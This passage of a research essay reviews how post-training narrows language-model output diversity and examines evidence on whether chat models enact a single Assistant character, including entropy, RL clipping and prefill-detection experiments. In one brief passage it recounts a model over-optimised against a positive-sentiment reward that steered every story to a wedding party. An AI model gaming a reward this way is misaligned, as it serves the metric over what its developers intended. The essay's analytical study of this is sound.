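With ρ = 0.2, reports from two single hours correlate at 0.2. Five reports a day for a week give k = 35, and the correlation between two such weekly averages rises to 0.90. A ρ of 0.2 is realistic for these traits. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, a study of more than 900 people over six days, found that differences between people accounted for 16% of the variation in extraversion and 26% in agreeableness. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found a higher share among older adults,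 between 31% and 55% for trait-related behaviours.

Stable averages do not prove that a person acts consistently across different kinds of situation. A student's classes, meals and parties are much the same from week to week, so some of the stability may come from the timetable. The students also rated themselves, and someone who always avoids the ends of a scale will look steady for that reason alone. Still, Fleeson found that some people consistently varied more than others. For extraversion, this difference reflected how strongly a person reacted to cues in the situation, so someone can be loud in company and silent alone, week after week.

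These results undermine any rule that infers character directly from how varied behaviour is. In terms of the entropy split in the previous section, most of the variety in a person's behaviour remains even when the observer knows who the person is. A fair test of a model therefore can't require the same behaviour in every situation, since by that standard most people would lack a character. It also needs choices from many situations, because a single occasion reveals little about average behaviour.

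### The objection from one body

Among people, a narrow writing style can often be traced to one person. If fifty anonymous letters share the same odd prepositions, a detective will suspect a single writer and will often be right. One could argue that ten similar answers from a chatbot likewise point to a single character.

But the detective knows, independently of the letters, that each one came from a human with one brain and one continuous memory, who has to live with earlier promises. The detective can therefore assume that each suspect is one person, and the style only helps to choose among them. Juola had four named candidates, and he still denied that his analysis proved anything, because someone else could have written like Rowling "by accident or design". The matter was settled when the Sunday Times asked Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed within a day that she was the author.

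Fleeson's studies also depended on knowing which reports came from the same person. The students reported under code names, so the researchers could group each student's reports before calculating any averages. If the reports had been mixed together without the code names, the scores alone would not have shown that the student who was boisterous on Friday night was the same person who was silent at noon on Saturday.

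Without this knowledge, a shared style has other explanations. A newspaper's copy editors can make fifty reporters sound alike, and one ghostwriter can give several politicians the same phrases. Training that rewards one way of answering could similarly make a network's characters sound alike.

The defender may reply, correctly, that a network is also a single thing, with one set of weights. But in this comparison the network corresponds to Austen, who was one person and wrote both Lydia and Collins.

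### Where the comparison stops

Researchers can sample a language model's response to the same prompt a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, but they cannot do this with a novelist writing the opening of a chapter. Human data therefore cannot show how much a person's answer would vary under repeated sampling. Fleeson's spreads describe behaviour across changing situations, while a model's output entropy for one prompt describes variation with the situation held fixed, so the two numbers are not comparable.

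Personality traits also differ from values. A student can be talkative at dinner and quiet in the library while caring equally about honesty in both places. Hartshorne and May's work on deceit in children bears more directly on the single-character claim, and it was part of the evidence for Mischel's low correlations. Weak consistency in honest behaviour would not show that the children lacked values, since a child may cheat on a test under pressure and regret it. But it would be a reason for caution about inferring a stable value from a few honest answers from a person or a model.

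A biographer can also learn what Austen valued from her letters, while someone studying a network has mainly its outputs and internal activity. Still, an author's outlook may show in the characters. When Burrows plotted Austen's speakers by their use of common words, most of the men fell on the formal, authoritative side and most of the women on the rambling, ungrammatical side. Butler took this as a sign that Austen ranked men above women and politeness above vulgarity, a ranking no character has to state. Butler also wondered whether Burrows had created or exaggerated the pattern by choosing to count grammatical words.

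## Measurements of narrowing after post-training

Most studies find that chat models give less varied answers than the base models they came from, but the size of the difference and the training stage responsible vary widely between models. The early evidence came from people trying prompts by hand on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Researchers now also measure how much variety each training stage removes, using open models whose developers publish the network after each stage.

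### Early observations on GPT-3

In the 2022 Conjecture post that started the argument about characters, janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" several times at temperature 1. The model kept replying that there was no one answer to this question, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave a wide range of replies. janus then edited the tuned model's answer partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. Even after an edit about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the answer ended with the same sentence as before, which left the decision to the individual. Several edits failed to change the ending before one did. janus found nothing like this in the base model, even at low temperatures.

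In a simpler test, when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change the preferred number, but an entirely different prompt often did. The new number was commonly 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. When janus formatted the prompt as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability fairly evenly, more so than davinci did on the same prompt. Putting the code inside a chat evened out the probabilities much less. The preference for 97 therefore depended on the kind of prompt, so it is unlikely to be a trait of the whole network.

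Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became incoherent, though the model kept to its usual answer until a nonsense token disrupted the text. A made-up distribution shows why. The top token has a probability of 99%, one sensible alternative has 0.1%, and 9,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.9%. At a temperature of 1.9, the sensible alternative rises only to about 0.4%, while the nonsense tokens together rise to 86%.

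OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without RLHF. Other researchers at Conjecture later tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models, and on one prompt it had the lowest entropy of the three. The researchers suggested that the penalty for diverging from the base model's distribution had kept the RLHF model's entropy from falling. They warned that they had tried few prompts.

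One reader replied that text-davinci-003 was obviously narrow to anyone who had asked it for poems, because it produced cheerful rhyming verse even when told not to rhyme. The entropy of a single number could not reveal this, and the reader doubted that the token entropy of longer texts would either.

### Varied wording, one ending

The reader's example was a model that Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, had described to janus. Christiano's colleagues had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Its continuation of any passage of fiction they gave it ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

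Suppose a model always ends its stories with a wedding, but picks each of the ten sentences before it from eight equally likely options. Those ten sentences have 30 bits of entropy in total, and the ending has none. Averaging token entropy over the story would show plenty of variety, even though someone who read ten of the stories would find them all the same.

Real models show a milder version of this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of wording and content separately in the open model family Olmo 3. For wording, it counted distinct words and phrases, with a correction for length. For content, it used a second network to turn each output into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and averaged the cosine distance between pairs of outputs. The base model's stories scored 0.23 for wording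 and 0.54 for content. Stories from a version trained to reason before answering were more varied in wording (0.80) but less varied in content (0.20). Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Content distance only roughly approximates answer-level entropy. One of the researchers who tested text-davinci-003 tried a similar measure and abandoned it because it placed similar completions far apart. Content distance also doesn't show which similarities matter. Two stories could score as alike because they share a lighthouse or because they take the same view of duty.

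### Stories and their implied authors

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, tried to connect repetitive stories to the range of authors a model can imitate. Literary theorists distinguish a text's real author from its implied author, the person a reader infers from the writing. Hamilton asked whether tuned models could still produce many implied authors.

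The prompts described an author by education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, and also set the audience and the type of story. Each of the six features had three options, one of which was usually to leave it unspecified. With two ways of phrasing the request, this gave 1,458 prompts. Hamilton ran them on three OpenAI models, producing 4,374 stories. The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had received only instruction tuning. The others were text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. A program grouped the stories by topic, using words and short phrases that recurred across them.

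The program found no coherent topic in most of the stories from the two older models. It found many topics in the gpt-3.5-turbo stories, some as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred regardless of which author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the newest model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors.

The repetition is clear, but the conclusion about authors goes further than the topic counts support. Two people can tell the same folktale about a village tree with different sympathies, and a program that groups stories by vocabulary would group their versions together. As with Austen's speakers, shared habits of language do not show how many characters there are. The study also had no base model for comparison, and its three models differed in more than the amount of preference training. It does show that describing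 a different author often did not change the story.

Newer models have their own recurring characters. One example in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) is a keeper named Elias who has spent forty years in a lighthouse and climbs 212 steps each night to tend a captured nebula. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. At least for that model, the training data offers a more ordinary explanation for the repeated Elias stories than a solitary, wistful author behind them.

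### Which stage of training narrows what

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) used the branching factor, the exponential of the average token entropy in nats. A branching factor of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, chat models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

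Yang and colleagues also compared the stages of post-training. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model writing stories, fine-tuning on examples lowered the branching factor by 42% and preference training by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning lowered it by 15% and preference training by 26%. In a separate set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two different methods of preference training each lowered it further to 2.17. A variant that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs lowered it less.

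Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, also at 7 billion parameters, through three lines of training from the same base model. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other reasoning models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on more varied sources. Both then had preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on each of 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6. The table gives the average change in content distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

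| Training line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety when it learned to copy two teacher models, which left little for preference training to remove. The Instruct line had more variety than Think after fine-tuning and then lost more in preference training. Instruct had started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety when it trained on broader data, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new data from the effect of further training itself.

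No single training stage causes narrowing in every case. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' outputs with a target level and finds that some models exceed it. Fine-tuning raised or lowered variety depending on the model and the dataset.

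Part of the fall in variety occurs because the model makes fewer mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%. Wrong answers differ from one another in many ways, so a model that gives fewer of them will look less varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the fall remained, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions and less than 10% on one of two programming tests.

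A model's answers can vary little and still be wrong. Taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single answer improved the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4 because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, the same method made all the models less accurate because they tended to converge on the misconception in the question. Low entropy there reflected a repeated error, which is weak evidence of any considered belief.

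Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models were narrow only because they reasoned before answering. When they suppressed the reasoning, variety stayed about the same on most tasks but rose from 0.09 to 0.22 for summaries of news articles, although they describe the result as no recovery at all. The quality of those summaries fell sharply, so the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

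Yang and colleagues found that narrowing can also occur without training the model that writes the text. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, and whenever its next-token prediction was uncertain, a much smaller chat model supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the large model's branching factor fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly steers a network towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations were already predictable. This resembles the earlier example in which a prompt makes an unmodified base model play one character. Their explanation is compatible with a change in the weights, since training could make the network produce such openings by itself. But a word like "Sure" affects the style and also commits the speaker to helping, so the experiment cannot separate a change of phrasing from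 a change of speaker.

### How rewards sharpen a distribution

Preference training can narrow outputs for reasons that have nothing to do with who is speaking. In a common version, the training program looks for a distribution p that earns a high average reward without moving far from the starting model's distribution p0. It maximises

average reward − b · KL(p‖p0), where KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / p0(y))

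The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as p moves away from p0. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution, as stated in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), is

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the only optimum, because any other distribution p falls short of the best score by exactly b · KL(p‖p*).

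Suppose a question has three acceptable answers, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The reward model scores the first at 1 and the other two at 0.9.

| Penalty strength b | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.06 |

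The first answer's odds against each of the others grow by a factor of exp(0.1 / b), which is about 2.7 at b = 0.1 and about 148 at b = 0.02. With a weak penalty, a slight preference among good answers becomes near certainty. The result is the same whether the reward model scored the first answer higher for being clearer or for being a little longer. If every high-scoring answer came from a patient, polite speaker, the formula would also concentrate probability on that speaker.

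If two correct answers start at 50% and 5% and earn the same reward, the first remains ten times as likely as the second for any value of b. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows more generally that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, tend to define a concentrated target. On that account, a training run can fully reach its target and still produce a narrow model.

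Raters can add to the effect just by preferring familiar phrasing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that are already likely under base models, even among equally correct ones. If this preference adds a bonus of a · log p0(y) to the reward, p0(y) in the formula is raised to the power 1 + a/b. With a and b both at 0.1, the power is 2, which sharpens the distribution over answers as much as a temperature of 0.5 would. If the three answers above had no other difference in reward, they would move from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 66%, 24% and 11%.

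Real networks may end up narrower than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. Ideally, training would keep the base model's distribution over valid answers and remove the invalid ones, but a given network may be unable to represent that distribution. Of the distributions it can represent, those with the highest share of valid answers tend to put nearly all their probability on a few outputs. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that training moves towards these distributions when the penalty is weak.

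Developers sometimes want the narrowing. A commenter on the janus post gave the example of a user who asks whether a claim is true when the model's probability for it is 80%. A good assistant should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" in the fifth. Users who ask for random numbers or story ideas, however, may want variety. In ordinary preference training, the reward model scores each answer separately and gives no reward for differing from the others. Such training can do little to teach a model to spread its choices evenly, so a favourite number such as 97 is a natural result.

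### Narrowing from random rewards

A more surprising cause is the software that carries out reinforcement learning. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards assigned at random. Such rewards cannot favour an honest character over a dishonest one, or even a correct answer over a wrong one, but token entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

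The training method draws several answers to a prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. Tokens in answers that scored above average become more likely, and tokens in the others become less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far each round of updates can push a token's probability. With a typical setting of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the start of the round, the training objective no longer rewards raising it further. A similar limit applies to tokens whose probability has fallen by more than 20%.

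These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. The upper limit never stops a token that starts at 90%, because a 20% rise would take it to 108%. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. When rewards are random, each token sometimes gains by chance, but clipping restricts only the rare token's gains. Over many rounds, probability moves towards tokens that were already common. The lower limit has the opposite effect, protecting rare tokens from large losses. With both limits at 0.2, the upper one had the stronger effect.

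The explanation depends on most positions in a text having one dominant token. Park and colleagues checked this in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Before training, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions, and after 360 steps this share had risen to 92%. They also ran the random-reward training on a network with freshly initialised weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Its entropy stayed roughly constant, as their explanation predicts.

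When models were trained with real rewards for correct mathematics, removing the upper limit kept entropy higher than under the standard settings, though it still fell. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining fall to the suppression of wrong reasoning. On four mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without the upper limit solved 58.5% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 53.5% under the standard settings. Average accuracy per attempt was about 38% in both cases. Engineers can therefore change how varied a model's attempts are with little effect on its average performance.

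Whether random rewards raise or lower entropy also depends on the starting distribution. In a small simulation with two options and no clipping, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards could raise entropy if the distribution was already very uneven. The results with random rewards show that entropy can fall even when the rewards contain no preference, which makes it more likely that a network that has not become one character would still show narrowing. They do not measure how much clipping contributes to narrowing in any commercial chatbot, whose rewards are not random.

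### Variety of outputs and variety of viewpoints

These studies measure well how much outputs vary, but they are much less suited to identifying what kind of variety has been lost. Karouzos and colleagues note that they can detect that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives have disappeared. A model could lose a whole political viewpoint and still produce widely varied outputs, or it could produce very similar texts that take different sides.

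Karouzos and colleagues' results on contested topics come close to the second case. On PRISM, a collection of value-laden prompts, content distance fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both finished models, one of the largest drops in the study. But according to a classifier that detects contradictions, the Think model's answers still tended to contradict one another, more than the Instruct model's did. The researchers could not tell whether the Think model was expressing a range of opinions or was merely incoherent. Either way, the similarity of its answers would not show that they came from a speaker with settled views.

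Stage-by-stage comparisons also leave some doubt about causes, because each stage of Olmo 3 used its own data and method and started from the model the previous stage produced. Karouzos and colleagues say that where the loss occurs varies with the data, but they don't claim to have isolated the data's effect. Their detailed findings come from one model family at one size. They may not hold for much larger models, given the reversal that Yang and colleagues saw between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

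Nearly all of these experiments sample answers that a model gives as the Assistant, which is the main gap in the evidence on the single-character claim. Hamilton varied the author requested in the prompt but measured only topics and names.

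## Entropy when the speaker or the source of the text changes

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. of the Institute for Advanced Study and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, keeps the network fixed and changes who is speaking and who wrote the text, so it covers more than the Assistant's own answers. It bears more directly on the single-character claim than other work on output entropy, and both sides could cite it.

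Lindsey also co-wrote the persona selection paper, which describes the Assistant as one character that post-training selects from many. G. and Lindsey ask whether further training changes the network's relation to that character. During pretraining, a network's predictions don't affect the next word, but in a chat every token it produces becomes part of its input. Post-training also typically adjusts only the Assistant's lines, often for how useful they are rather than how likely. G. and Lindsey suggest that such training might move a network from simulating the Assistant to *enaction*, their word for acting as the character. They expected an enacting network to behave differently on text it had generated itself (*on-policy* text) and to settle early on what it would say.

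### The same network reading different texts

A language model can process text that it did not write. At each position in the text, it returns a probability distribution over the next token. The average entropy of these distributions measures how uncertain its predictions are.

For Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text, equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively. Web pages also differ from chat answers in subject and layout, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of authorship. In a test with simulated conversations, all five chat models had lower entropy on the Assistant's turns than on the user's, but a small Qwen model had written the user's turns, so the test cannot separate the effects of role and authorship.

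G. and Lindsey separated the effect of the speaker from that of the text's source by having five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Llama then read all the answers in three layouts: in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and with no chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every layout, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn. The Assistant's turn itself also lowered entropy. Llama's base model had nearly the same entropy on these texts whichever model wrote them, and the layout made only a modest difference.

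Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, even though some of the answers sound very similar to a human reader. If Llama's answers were simply more predictable than the others, the other four models should also have had their lowest entropy on them.

The effect grew with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the models' own text. The paper's summary describes on-policy entropy as three to four times lower across size classes, which cannot be true of the smallest models in this matched comparison. Each size class contained only two or three models, so differences in training may explain some of the trend.

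### When the effect appears in training

G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training to find out when the gap arises. Each time, the model read its own answers and those of the five chat models.

| Stage | Own text in the Assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After fine-tuning on examples | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
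| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a gap that widened more |

Fine-tuning produced an effect that depended on the Assistant's label, and preference training extended it to text without the label. The narrowing measured in the smaller Olmo 3 models followed a different pattern, with the Think line losing most of its variety during fine-tuning. A model can therefore narrow at one stage and acquire part of the self/other gap at another.

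Neither fine-tuning nor preference training requires the model to practise on its own output, so G. and Lindsey were surprised that these stages were enough. However, the model's own answers also changed from stage to stage, which confounds the result. If later versions of Olmo wrote plainer prose, their entropy on it could fall for that reason alone.

### Pirates and the default Assistant

G. and Lindsey told all five models to be a pirate, and then a scientist, and repeated the comparison. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. For example, Llama playing a pirate had lower entropy on its own pirate prose than on Qwen's. If low entropy were a mark of the Assistant, it should have disappeared when the prompt assigned another character.

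They then had Llama write as each of eight characters and read every text as each of the eight, which gives 64 combinations. Entropy was lowest when the default Assistant was both writer and reader, slightly higher when another character played both roles, and higher still when the writing and reading characters differed. The base model showed a much weaker version of this pattern.

The table shows that entropy can be low when the network plays a pirate as well as when it plays the Assistant. An experimenter who saw only low entropy could not infer which character the network was playing, let alone that it could play no other. The measurement tracks how well a text fits the speaker that the network predicts from the prompt.

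The results also show that the Assistant is privileged, since every departure from it reduced the network's confidence, even when the same network wrote and read the text. G. and Lindsey interpret their combined results as a shift from simulation towards enaction, and they propose that entropy measures the penalty a network incurs for simulating anyone other than itself. They are fairly cautious, saying that the default Assistant seems privileged "to an extent". The results support a strong default character but do not show that it has replaced the others, since playing a pirate reduced confidence only slightly.

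Entropy cannot show whether the pirate is a different character or, as a defender of the single-character claim might argue, only the Assistant playing a role. A real change of character and a well-practiced role could both produce confident pirate prose.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up on the same Llama model, shows how quickly text can change which speaker the network predicts. Llama answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It was then given each answer under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising as under the matching role prompt, but much of the difference had gone by the 80th token. G. compares this to Bayesian updating, in which the network first predicts the Assistant and shifts towards the pirate as evidence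 accumulates. If the network had lost the ability to model other speakers, the text should have remained surprising.

### How surprise affects later entropy

A language model can have low entropy on its own text without recognising an author. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to a simpler process, in which a predictable word makes the network more confident about the words after it.

The *surprise* of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the network gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of about 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has about 4.6. When a network samples from its own distribution, the average surprise is Σ p (−log p), which is the entropy H. H is therefore the baseline for judging whether a token is more or less surprising than expected.

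To measure this, the researchers took a fixed text, added one token chosen from anywhere between the most and least likely, and recorded how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here, a is the sensitivity to unexpected tokens and β is the change that follows a token of average surprise. The sensitivity was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a chat. β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat. The table shows the formula's results for a starting entropy of 1 nat, with made-up values of a = 0.3 and two values of β.

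| Surprise of the added token | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1 nat | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 nats | 1.30 | 1.10 |

When β is zero, ordinary sampling keeps entropy level on average, because the average token is as surprising as expected. The base model's entropy likewise stayed about flat when it wrote at temperature 1. At lower temperatures, the sampler picks likely tokens more often, so the average surprise falls below H and entropy declines as the text grows. At a high temperature, entropy rises. Part of the mechanism therefore exists before any post-training. In a chat, entropy falls even after a token of average surprise, although the experiment measured this only where the answer begins.

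Interventions inside the network supported the same conclusion. Some patterns of its internal activity correspond to different levels of surprise. Pushing the network towards the high-surprise patterns raised its output entropy, and pushing it towards the low-surprise ones lowered it. The network also represents its own entropy, in directions that differ sharply between its own text and another model's. But pushing along the directions found for its own text changed the output by only about 0.05 nats, so this representation seems to have little effect on the entropy.

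Yang and colleagues provide independent support. They replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then declined again in both base and chat models. In another test, they gave a model a task, a plan and one message reporting how the plan was going. The branching factor was higher when the message upset the plan or consisted of noise than when it was expected, though the difference was smaller in heavily post-trained models. They also saw a decline during ordinary writing at temperature 1, whereas G. and Lindsey's base model stayed flat, possibly because Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens before sampling, which lowers the average surprise much as a low temperature does.

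A base model has no settled Assistant character to recognise, yet its entropy responds to surprising text in a similar way. The self/other gap could therefore come from ordinary prediction. G. and Lindsey offer one possible explanation, in which post-training makes the Assistant's lines more predictable to the network, predictable lines lower its entropy, and lower entropy makes the next line more predictable still.

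### Choosing a topic before the first word

The paper also measures entropy over topics, a kind of answer-level entropy. G. and Lindsey gave the Llama chat model and its base model eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and drew 50 answers to each at temperature 1. For all eight requests, the chat model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's, and its answers covered fewer topics overall.

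They then interfered with the choice by using a *prefill*, an opening that the experimenter writes into the model's answer. "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, but after the open request it may conflict with the food that the model was about to choose. In all eight areas, the chat model's later text had higher entropy when the same opening followed the open request. The base model showed the reverse, presumably because naming a food narrows the otherwise wide range of possible continuations. The contrast suggests that the chat model had something like a plan that the opening disrupted.

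The model thus appears to commit to a topic, and it tends to choose the same one each time. As with the repeated outlines discussed earlier, the need to plan explains only why the model commits. The repetition must have another cause, such as training that concentrates probability on one topic. A fixed choice of food is also weak evidence of what a speaker values.

Early commitment also occurs in base models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that instruction tuning refined planning already present in the base model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models that could plan represented a word such as "accountant" in advance, which caused them to write "an" instead of "a". This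 ability grew with model size, as the self/other gap does, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

### Could familiarity explain the Assistant's lead?

Chat models have trained intensively on the Assistant's lines and much less on a pirate's, so the Assistant's privilege may simply reflect greater confidence on familiar material. G. and Lindsey suggest that familiarity and likelihood both contribute.

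How much a model has trained on each side of a conversation explains a good deal of the difference between the Assistant and the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters on the user's side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They then measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise, on what real users had written in a separate collection. It was 14.9 for the new model, 40.3 for the ordinary chat model of that size and 90.0 for the base model. Perplexity on human text is not output entropy, but the result shows that training can make the user's side of a conversation predictable too.

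A model can also have low entropy because it is familiar with a text, without taking on the character of the text's author. In G.'s follow-up, Llama had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence.

Still, training on a kind of text doesn't explain everything. Llama was presumably trained on little pirate prose from any chat model, yet it was more confident on its own pirate prose than on Qwen's. Likelihood explains this case better, since a model's own samples are by construction text to which it assigns high probability, and the surprise mechanism then lowers the entropy of what follows. Exposure to assistant-style writing isn't enough to produce a self/other gap either. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' account of that model, reports that they mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of pretraining. The base model had therefore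 already seen a good deal of such text, but it showed no gap.

Olmo 3 would allow a sharper test. Its Think line learned to respond mostly from answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers for its preference training. None of these teachers is among the five models whose text G. and Lindsey used for comparison. If Olmo's entropy were as low on its teachers' answers as on its own, familiarity with the training text could explain the gap. If its entropy remained lower on its own answers, even with wording and quality matched, something more specific to the model would be involved. To test the Assistant's lead over other characters, researchers could train one base model as a pirate and another as the Assistant, on equal amounts of text. If each were most confident in its trained role, the lead would depend on which character was trained.

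Until someone runs such tests, practice and surprise together are enough to explain most of the entropy results. This explanation is compatible with enaction, because practice may be how a network comes to act as a character. But it means the entropy pattern is only weak evidence that the network has moved from practice to enaction.

### Reporting who wrote a text

Because low entropy can arise in such ordinary ways, it matters whether a model can also report that a text is its own. G. and Lindsey found that Llama could often report whether they had prefilled the start of its answer. This ability relied on a different mechanism from the entropy effect.

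A network stores intermediate results for each word of a user's request and uses them while writing. After Llama had written about a food of its own choice, the researchers replaced the stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". Llama could then wrongly report that someone had prefilled its answer. The swap produced this error in all eight areas, though the right moment for it varied. The reverse swap made Llama much less likely to report a real prefill. In the five areas tested, the probability of a report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

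The part of the swap within the network's representations of entropy and surprise had no effect on the report, and the rest produced the full effect. A drop in entropy therefore doesn't indicate that the network is about to identify itself as the author, and a correct report need not result from the drop.

G. also asked Llama to judge who had written one-sentence summaries of news articles. As the default Assistant, it gave the answer "Me" a probability of at least 0.85 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written ones and for the memorised texts, so low entropy alone does not decide these answers. But the probability was about as high for summaries by its own base model, which suggests that Llama was judging whether it could have written them. The answer depended more on the character than on the network, since the probability was also high for summaries Llama had written as a librarian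 (0.89) but low for those it had written as a pirate (0.05).

When Llama judged in character, 22 different characters each claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78. Their mistakes were asymmetric. For example, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For such distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether they claimed a text was how much lower their entropy was than the Assistant's on that text. G. tried 22 other characters as the reference point instead of the Assistant, and none worked as well overall. The Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive readers. G. suggests that a pirate, when asked whether it wrote something, in effect compares itself with the Assistant as the most likely alternative author, but this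 mechanism is still a conjecture.

This is the best evidence in either paper that the Assistant has a special status. It also depends on the network distinguishing the pirate from the Assistant, which would be odd if only one character were left.

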